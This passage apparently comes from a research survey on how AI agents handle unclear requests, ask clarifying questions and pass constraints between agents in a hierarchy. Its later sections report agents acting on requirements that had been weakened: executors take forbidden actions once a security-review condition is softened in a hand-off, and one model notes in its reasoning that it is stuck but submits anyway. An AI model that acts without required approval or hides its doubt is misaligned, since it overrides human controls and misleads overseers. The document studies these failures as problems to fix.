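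A hierarchical agent is partly protected from the effects of mistaking means for ends. Its lower level is supposed to treat a subgoal as an end, but an option for reaching the instrumental goal stops once the agent arrives. The upper level then chooses the option that leads to the terminal goal if it uses the true reward, but it can keep choosing to stay where it is if it has learned the mixture. Marklund and colleagues didn't study an agent with levels, but their example suggests that mistaking means for ends does the most damage at the level that chooses subgoals.

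### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy address this problem by having the learner fit two functions, one for the reward within a clip and one for what the person expects afterward. The person tends to choose the clip with the higher "bootstrapped return", the sum of its rewards plus the value the person expects from its last state onward. Under assumptions about how people's preferences between clips relate to their preferences over whole futures, the researchers prove that the learned reward function expresses what the person wants even if their expectations are wrong.

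A test of this used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one edge and reappear at the opposite one. The two people made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares.

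Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancel out. The comparisons in Theorem 2 instead start in the same state and end in different ones, so the reward cancels out and only the expectations remain. A better model of the person can't recover the reward from such choices unless the learner also knows how the person thinks the world works. Designers therefore need to choose both their questions and their model carefully.

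The method assumes that people see everything relevant in a clip and have fixed ideas about how the world works. It also depends on clips that show outcomes. A learner that only watches people act has less evidence, since their actions may not reveal whether they got what they wanted.

### Learning from people who plan in levels

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from actions, has a related problem. Someone who crosses a city by taxi may never have considered borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be faster. A learner that assumes they compared every option may conclude that they value the taxi ride itself.

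Cundy and Filan extend Ramachandran and Amir's model of imperfect choice among actions to cover choice among options, where an option can be a single action or a familiar routine. The learner sees only the actions, so it adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced them.

Suppose a driver makes a four-step detour along a familiar road (the numbers are invented). A learner without options gives each step a probability of 90% if the driver likes the road and 10% otherwise. Over four steps, this favours the explanation that the driver likes the road by 6,561 to 1. If the learner accounts for the driver taking this route from habit 20% of the time even without liking the road, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The first learner counted a single decision to follow the habit as four separate pieces of evidence.

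Cundy and Filan found this kind of error in a simulated taxi task with about 6.7 million possible reward functions. As data from more trips were added, the standard method assigned less and less probability to the true reward function, while the hierarchical method continued to assign it a high probability. They then gave the hierarchical method only a list of likely destinations for the driver's routines, without specifying which ones the driver used. After five trips, it assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method.

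They also used data from real people playing *Wikispeedia*, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. The learner had to tell a player's target from a random article at the same distance, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching popular articles raised accuracy modestly, from 62% to 66%.

This was an early workshop paper, and its method doesn't scale well. The number of option sequences that fit a person's actions can grow exponentially, and the set of routines a person might have is even larger.

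Later researchers have mostly taken a different approach. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that behaviour switches among a fixed number of reward functions, one for each intention. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also recovers separate intentions, each with its own reward map, from unlabelled demonstrations. According to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), such models are still hard to fit because the learner must solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem inside the problem of estimating the intentions. *SPLASH!* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by having demonstrators choose options such as "attack" or "defend" directly.

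A learner can identify someone's intentions without knowing which of them are final goals. If a person fills a kettle and then makes tea, the learner could assign a separate reward to each activity and conclude that the person values a full kettle for its own sake.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a belief about top-level goals. Its method needs someone to supply a list of possible goals and the ways to break each one into smaller tasks. Making soup, for example, might involve picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. The method estimates how likely each goal is to produce the observed actions, allowing for different breakdowns, different orders and unfinished work, and then calculates a probability for each goal. An earlier method could only accept or reject a goal, so it ruled out soup if a cook picked up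 a plate that wasn't part of any soup recipe. The new method can keep soup as a likely goal, and it did better than the earlier one on two benchmarks.

### When people care about the steps

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a step as only a means when the person cares how it is done. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz et al., 2026) gives each level of an agent its own reward for following such preferences. The upper level's reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous option o⁻, the state s and the next option o, so it can encode a preference about the order of subtasks. The lower level's reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the option in progress and the action a, so it can encode a preference about how to carry out that subtask.

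An ordinary reward function, r(s, a), can't express some of these preferences. One test instruction was to deliver a different type of object from the last one, but the state didn't record what the last one was. A designer could presumably fix this by adding the previous subtask to the state, but the reward would then no longer depend only on the physical situation.

In the experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote reward code from English instructions. The researchers trained agents on this code and kept those that completed the task. The table shows the percentage of these agents that achieved the best possible combined score for the task and the instructions.

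| Simulated task | One reward function | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

In the salad task, the instruction was about what order to chop the vegetables in. A single reward function could have expressed this, but its code had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one candidate did so correctly. Separate rewards are therefore easier to write even when they aren't necessary. Thirty people also watched videos from the rescue and salad tasks and rated how well the agents followed the instructions. On chopping order, they gave the agents with separate rewards 4.47 out of 5 and the others 1.70.

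The comparison somewhat favours separate rewards, because the researchers sorted the instructions by level for that method but gave the other method one combined description. People rarely sort their real requests this way. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models would probably make fewer coding errors with either method.

Qian and colleagues use a single reward function at each level, with no probability distribution over alternatives, but their design suggests how preference uncertainty could be divided between the levels. The upper level would hold uncertainty about which subtasks a person wants and in what order, while the lower level would hold uncertainty about how to carry out each subtask, so that it could respond to new evidence as it works.

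### Asking about possible subgoals

An agent can also ask the person which steps matter. Tulli and colleagues call places that every route passes through "bottleneck states". The landmarks seemed to be bottlenecks for the tourist on the way to the museum. Their agent considers several models of how the person might think the world works, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats all of them as possible unstated subgoals.

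The agent doesn't need to ask about every candidate. Suppose the candidates are a bridge, a square and a market, and the tourist has time for the bridge and either of the other two, but not all three. The agent can ask whether the tourist wants to see the square. If not, it plans a route past the bridge and the market without asking anything else. If so, it asks about the market. When each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, this takes 1.5 questions on average instead of three. If the agent can't reach some candidate at all, Tulli and colleagues prove that it should ask about that one first, because a yes would mean that no plan can satisfy the person.

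On 4-by-4 grids, this strategy needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the environment, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. On 8-by-8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments and saved none in the fourth. Eliminating candidates on the larger grids took over five minutes to compute. The strategy also prioritizes asking fewer questions over finding a shorter route, so it may lead the tourist past a landmark they don't care about to avoid asking.

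A simulated user answered every question correctly in these tests, and Tulli and colleagues leave studies with real people to future work. Real people's answers may be less reliable. For example, a tourist may say they want to cross the bridge only because they think it is the only way to the museum. It would be better to tell them about the metro and ask whether they would still like to cross the bridge.

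## Do language-model agents notice an unclear request, and when must they ask?

Suppose a person asks an online shopping agent to "find me a shirt" and gives no size or colour. The agent can have high confidence that searching for shirts is a sensible next step, even though the request doesn't specify which shirt the person wants. With a complete request, it may instead have low confidence in its next step because dozens of products look alike. The agent has reason to ask the person in the first case and to search more carefully in the second, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them.

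Most of the evidence about whether agents notice this difference comes from single agents working through long tasks, without subagents.

### Two scores instead of one

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent write down two ratings at every step. Request uncertainty, u, is how much the request leaves open. It is 0 if there is exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence, c, is how likely the next action is to make progress, given the agent's current understanding of the task. Because c depends on that understanding, it can be high even when the agent has misread the request.

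The agent writes u before it chooses an action. If u is at least 0.5, it must ask for clarification; otherwise it goes ahead. It keeps both numbers in its history for later reference, with a short explanation of each. The method uses only prompting, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed.

Matsnev tested the method in a simulated online store and a simulated household, and made half the tasks unclear by deleting details from the requests. Unclear store requests gave only the type of product and the price limit, without details such as colour and material. Unclear household requests left out either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an unclear task received the full request and carried on.

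The table compares the method's F1 score with that of an agent that reports and remembers a single confidence score. F1 combines precision (the share of tasks the agent asked about that were unclear) with recall (the share of unclear tasks that the agent asked about).

| Model | Store, one score | Store, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
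| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The second score clearly helps, but an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), and the two-score method barely beats this in the household and does worse in the store. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the unclear shopping tasks, and most of the shopping tasks it asked about were clear. F1 is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked about just under half of the unclear tasks and almost never about a clear one, which many users would prefer to constant questions.

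Asking more often didn't reliably lead to better work. When DeepSeek reported two scores, it asked about 93% of the unclear household tasks but completed only 23% of all household tasks, compared with 56% when it reported one score. Averaged over every model and test, success fell from 28.6% for the simplest single-score agent to 27.0% for the two-score agent. Matsnev attributes this to the agent spending its reasoning on whether the request is clear instead of on the task, which is plausible, though the average difference is small. Models were overconfident about their actions in every test.

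Request uncertainty is a single score, not a probability distribution over preferences. From a score of 0.5, the drink-making robot could infer that "something warm to drink" leaves something open, but not that the person is 60% likely to want tea and 40% likely to want coffee. The robot couldn't use the score to compare asking a question with bringing a tray that suits both preferences. The written explanation might name the alternatives, but the rule for asking uses only the score.

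### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

An agent's doubt about its current step can also come from a choice it made earlier. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two sources. Let x be the task and yₜ the agent's decision at step t. Then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term on the right is the "intrinsic" uncertainty, the spread that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the "extrinsic" uncertainty, the spread due to the fact that the earlier decisions could have gone differently.

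For example, suppose the robot faces the same request many times. It starts making tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time. It then always reaches for the teapot for tea and the filter for coffee. The second step has no intrinsic uncertainty, because the first decision settles it. Its extrinsic uncertainty is 0.97 bits, nearly as much as a fair coin toss.

Suppose the robot always starts on tea, although 40% of the people who make this request want coffee. Both terms are then zero. Duan and colleagues note that an earlier decision that never varies passes no uncertainty on to later ones. Their measure therefore describes how much the agent's own behaviour varies, and an agent that always makes the same wrong assumption will look certain. Like Matsnev's score, it isn't a belief about what the person wants.

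Calculating the extrinsic term exactly would require exploring every combination of earlier decisions. Duan and colleagues instead sample ten runs of each task, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and estimate the term from how similar the alternatives are. They measured how well the total predicts failure using AUROC, the probability that a wrong result gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one (0.5 is chance). On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp averaged 0.77 across five models, and the best competing method averaged 0.75. On questions that take several steps to answer, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

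These gains are modest, but leaving out the inherited part lowered UProp's score on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points for every model. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total after the first few steps. The models, all now old, were GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The tests didn't vary how clear the request was. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes a related method, SAUP, that gives more weight to uncertainty at the steps that matter most.

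### How often agents ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from complete tasks to test what agents do when a request is incomplete. The tasks came from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects; and MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on a wide range of software tools. The paper distinguished four kinds of information.

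| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary", without the length or audience |
| Constraint | Which rules or thresholds apply | "List top customers", without how to rank them |
| Input | Where to find the data | "Use the latest dataset", without its location |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", without which team |

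A language model identified pieces of each request that could be removed. It gave each piece two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much the task depended on it and one for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal was the first score multiplied by one minus the second, so even a vital detail had a priority of zero if its second score was 1. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened requests. Of the 285 tasks in the final set, agents always failed 121 without the missing information, had mixed results on 94, and worked out the missing information and succeeded on 70.

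Agents could question a simulated user, who knew what was missing and answered only questions about that. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
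| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Answers from a user helped a lot on MCP-Atlas. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve every original task within three attempts, but it solved 47% of the shortened ones without a user to ask and 78% with one. On SWE-Bench Pro, access to a user raised GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. A low rate of asking isn't always a fault, since agents could complete 35 of the 100 coding tasks without asking. But the same model can ask in most runs on one kind of work and hardly ever on another, so its rate of asking on one kind is a poor guide to how it will behave on others.

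The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Being able to ask raised the share of intermediate checks it passed by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 points with the executive. So the model does ask less when interruptions are a greater burden on the user, at least when it is told that they are. It also asked more often when the missing information was essential.

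Vague phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas leaving the detail out entirely sometimes made the gap easier to notice. An orchestrator could easily write such phrases when summarising a user's request for a subagent.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks, giving most of them three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent needs and can't look up or guess. They hid most blockers where an agent would find them only after starting work. One database task, for example, involves counting "quick pit stops" but doesn't define how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who supplies the answer if the question is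 about a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database and related business information, and 11% when it could read only the task description. In a hierarchical system, an orchestrator that divides up a request without opening the files would probably miss most of these blockers, and a subagent would be the first to encounter them. The experiment involved only one agent, so this is an inference.

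The next table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. It also gives the percentage of blockers each model asked about.

| Model | Database: all information | Database: had to ask | Database: blockers found | Code: all information | Code: had to ask | Code: blockers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
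| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The success rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in only about 14% of runs. The percentage of blockers found better measures how often the models noticed a gap and acted on it, but it is still low, especially for code. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary software practice that they fill gaps with a standard solution without asking.

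Noticing a gap and asking about it were separate skills. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without any sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the gap, but in 45% of what the researchers called its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. This is collapse in a language-model agent, because the agent writes down its doubt but the doubt has no effect on what it does.

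Training can improve both skills. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B, a small open model, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, they also rewarded it by the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on code tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a checklist for databases.

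Newer models do far better. As of December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon at 62.0. The scores are unlabeled but are probably percentages of tasks solved, because those for GPT-5.4 (9.7) and GPT-5.3-Codex (4.3) are close to the averages of those models' success rates in the table. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but solved about 24% of tasks in the original study. But Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, so the earlier studies shouldn't be taken to describe the best current agents.

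The software around the model also affects how often it asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran blocker tasks in ordinary coding tools, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, the agents rarely asked, in some cases because the tool discourages questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. After the researchers added a question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask, success rose from 7% to 53% in Codex, but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code.

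Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions, so a user can't assume that an instruction that works in one tool will work in another. Codex improved most when the instructions said that it must ask and would fail otherwise. Claude Code improved when the instructions no longer let it skip a question by inferring the answer from existing code.

### When an answer arrives too late

Even a good question loses value if the agent has already done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model this with a quantity C(t), the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. They treat these actions as commitments that the agent can't undo, which limits the value of information at time t:

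VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

Suppose that learning a report's format at the start would be worth 10. Once C has reached 0.6, learning it is worth at most 4, and possibly less, since the agent also has to reconcile its earlier work with the new information.

Gulati and colleagues expected C to grow quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal shapes everything the agent does. They expected it to grow more slowly for missing inputs, which affect only the steps that use them. An agent can also find some inputs by exploring, for instance by opening several tables to see which one holds the customer records.

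The bound is more useful as an intuition than as an exact law because, taken literally, C would equal 1 after one action that depended on the goal, and learning the goal after that would be worthless. C makes more sense as the share of the possible benefit that the agent can no longer recover. This share depends on how easily the agent can undo its work. In the drink example, a wrong start mattered little until the robot used the last of the milk.

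To measure the effect of timing, the researchers took 84 of Pu and colleagues' shortened tasks and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent would have asked. The user mentioned it in a casual message, along the lines of "by the way, please give me the result in CSV format". The message came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the average length of runs in which the agent had the full request. In two further conditions, the agent received the information at the start or never. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted every task three times under each condition, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the same for the MCP-Atlas tasks, for a total of 6,048 runs.

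The table gives the chance of success in at least one of three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
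| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, while agents that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, but all the models assumed JSON, a format mainly for programs. When they were told at 10%, they produced CSV from the beginning. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all of them had finished in the wrong format.

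Success declined more gently when the missing information was an input, from 0.46 to 0.25, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway. That seems too generous, because having the input from the start raised success by 0.24, while getting it 30% of the way through raised success by only 0.03, about an eighth of the possible gain. Goal information still provided a quarter of its possible gain at that point. The input curve looks flatter partly because input information raised success less to begin with.

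Coding tasks followed a different pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task had a success rate of 0.71, against 0.46 for one that never learned it. So the researchers' general warning that an answer past the midpoint is worse than no answer doesn't hold for goals or inputs in these tasks. Code may be easier to revise than the results of a short chain of tool calls. Some of the coding tasks were also so short that all five messages arrived after the first action, which would make timing appear to matter less. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely, even with full information, that it was impossible to see whether it mattered when they learned the goal.

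The samples are small. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from 18 pairs of task and model, so 0.78 represents 14 successes and 0.39 represents 7. The early decline is steep enough to take seriously, but exactly when an answer stops helping isn't well established. Gulati and colleagues also report that results for the same tasks were similar across models, and take this as evidence that timing effects come from the task rather than the model. However, they compared success rates, which would be similar anyway if some tasks were hard for every model.

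### When agents ask by themselves

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions during unclear office tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing of questions about goals matters as much in these tasks as it did on MCP-Atlas, the models asked much too late.

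The instructions in these sessions warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to ask for it, so the rates may overstate how often the models would ask unprompted. Yet Pu and colleagues found much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same three models on the same benchmark. The free sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but asking a question in about half of a set of unclear tasks isn't obviously excessive. Even with its questions, though, it completed only 3% of its sessions, while Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%.

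These findings conflict about when an agent should ask. Goal information can lose most of its value early, but the database experiment suggests that an agent can't identify many of the gaps until it has looked around. But looking around often commits the agent to very little. In the office tasks, no action in the first tenth of a run was wasted, because opening a browser and finding the right page are useful under almost any reading of the request. An agent can therefore start with such steps, as the robot did by filling the kettle, and ask before it takes a step that depends on the answer.

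This is harder for an orchestrator that delegates at the start. If its subagents do the exploring, it has already divided the task by the time one of them finds the gap, and it gets that information only if the subagent reports it.

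## What is lost when one language-model agent hands work to another?

Suppose a company asks a team of agents to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. The first agent checks the rules and correctly reports that sharing anything outside the company requires a security review, and that nobody has given approval. A second agent turns this report into instructions but calls the approval a formality that can come later. The third agent notes that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

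*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a hand-off can pass on a fact without the constraint it imposes. Every agent in the chain knew the approval was missing, but by the end this no longer prevented any action.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

Sun and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each task, an action was forbidden until someone resolved a condition. A reviewer read the full record and identified the condition, then a generator wrote the hand-off. An executor read the hand-off, the goal and some notes, then chose an action, but it couldn't see the policy itself.

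The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every episode, and the true permissions never changed, so any failure came later. In the control episodes, the hand-off stated the condition directly. In the others, the generator wrote the hand-off under an influence that might weaken the condition, such as an existing plan or a need to be brief. A condition counted as "deactivated" if the hand-off no longer required it to be met before the forbidden action.

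| How the generator treated the condition | Condition deactivated | Executor chose forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
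| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression deactivated the most conditions, but leaving approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. An executor may still choose a safe action if it reads nothing about approval, but reading that approval can wait gives it a reason to go ahead.

These percentages measure how much harm such hand-offs do but don't show how often agents write them. The researchers chose influences they expected to weaken conditions, and they told the executor to treat mere caveats as non-blocking. For the repeated compression, a single model response simulated the whole chain of summaries. Results also varied widely between models. Across all versions of the task, GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% of conditions and never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode deactivated 64.8% and chose forbidden actions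 in 58.3% of episodes.

### Mentioned but no longer governing

Sun and colleagues distinguish "semantic availability" (a fact is still in the record) from "operational preservation" (the fact still restricts what the next agent may do). They describe a condition with four fields: a label indicating that work must stop, the prerequisite, the person or body that can resolve it, and a safe alternative for the meantime.

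To test whether these fields matter, they ran each of 64 hand-offs, nearly all with deactivated conditions, through two executors. They then either repaired the hand-offs or left them alone and changed the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the condition | Executor chose forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
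| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the safe alternative | 91.4% | 0% |
| Hand-off unchanged, executor told to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The full repair also replaced the hand-off's recommended action with the safe one, which makes the drop to zero less surprising. But the repair without the safe alternative worked just as well, even though it left the recommendation unchanged.

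Telling the executor to check authorization corrected its final action but not the hand-off itself. The condition was still deactivated in 95.3% of these hand-offs, so another agent that later read the same text without the extra instruction would have the same problem. Anyone who looked only at the final action would probably conclude that the hand-off had worked.

After repeated compression, the prerequisite itself was missing or too weak to count in about 74% of hand-offs. Many of the deactivations in the 97.2% figure were therefore ordinary omissions rather than subtle changes of emphasis.

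*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "constraint drift". A constraint has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, tied to the agent's authority, checkable against what the action would do, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. Drift is the loss of any of these properties. For example, an agent might remember "do not delete outside auth" as "clean up irrelevant files". When an agent delegates, permission to inspect files can grow into permission to edit them. Li and colleagues also look for drift in messages, tool calls, records of why an action was allowed, and training that rewards finishing a task at the expense of its rules.

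One study replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that handled private information. Filtering the final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9% of runs, but private information still passed through internal messages or shared memory in 68.8%. Checking each transfer as well reduced this internal exposure to 4.6%. These results support the claim that a clean final answer can hide earlier failures, though agents in a replay can't react when their messages are changed. The study didn't test delegated authority, and the claim that permissions widen as agents delegate rests on examples.

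### Lost, never obtained or ignored

A subagent can do the wrong thing for reasons other than a poor hand-off. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes in a test where language models build agents for a simulated business client. An orchestrator interviews the client and explores the data, then delegates the programming to a subagent. The subagent can open files in a shared workspace, but each call starts a new conversation, and the subagent learns only what the orchestrator writes down.

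Most lost context is hard to measure, so the researchers searched for the exact names of data fields, which either appear in the finished code or don't. They attributed each failure to one of three causes:

- **Hand-off loss:** the orchestrator knew the name but never included it in any of its instructions to the subagent.
- **Elicitation gap:** the orchestrator never obtained the name.
- **Implementation error:** the subagent received the name and still got it wrong.

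In the drink example, these would correspond to a robot that learns the person wants coffee but doesn't pass that to its brewing level, one that never learns what the person wants, and one whose brewing level receives "coffee" but makes tea.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 losses involved the field that held attached documents. Only 126 builds needed that field, so the loss rate among them was 23%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for the text under three plausible but incorrect names, so the finished agent never received the contract it was supposed to review. Builds for this type of document review accounted for 24 of the losses. Among these builds, the average score was 0.18 with a hand-off loss and 0.44 without one.

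Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field in 18 attempts each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it four times, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it eight times. The researchers also ran three of the models in Claude Code or Codex, where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification directly. In those runs, the models never failed to read attachments.

Another 25 failures involved the fields that the finished agent had to return, and none came from the hand-off. In 19, the orchestrator never obtained the field names, and in the other six the subagent had them but made a mistake. The best model obtained 65% of the client's requirements, compared with 83% for human builders. A better hand-off can't supply a preference that the orchestrator never learned, so it helps to identify which failure occurred before trying to fix it.

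The 9.9% is a lower bound. If the orchestrator passed on a name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted the mistake as an implementation error. It also couldn't detect the loss of less exact information, such as a client's explanation of why a rule exists. Doubts about what the client wants would be this kind of information.

### Guesses on the way down, silence on the way up

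*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with orchestrators on simple research questions, such as when several books came out. The orchestrators couldn't search the web themselves. For that, they had to send questions to subagents running the same model, and they received only the subagents' final answers. For facts from before the models' training ended, single agents got 77% right and orchestrators got 74% to 77%. For newer facts, single agents got 75% right, orchestrators that had to delegate got 66%, and orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate got 64%.

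One reason was that orchestrators added guesses to their questions. The book tasks listed titles without saying what kind of work each one was. When GPT-5 was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that name. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the user was asking about the novel. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a new title was, it was right in only 4% to 6% of cases.

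This is close to preference uncertainty, because the request was ambiguous and the orchestrator resolved it in the hand-off without saying so. In another case, GPT-5 asked a subagent about a film called *The Calamity Club*. The subagent's search results pointed to the correct book three times, but it guessed 1913 for the film, and the orchestrator accepted this. The evidence reached the lower level, as it did when the person walked in with coffee beans, but the instruction gave the subagent no reason to use it. Adding details isn't always a mistake. When orchestrators recognised a book, the author they added was usually correct and could help the subagent find the right one.

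Orchestrators also missed information that their subagents had. When a website blocked access to a page, a single agent could see the error and try elsewhere, but an orchestrator learned of the problem only if its subagent reported it. The single agent answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This doesn't prove that the missing error messages caused the gap, because pages may have failed on harder questions in one arrangement than in another.

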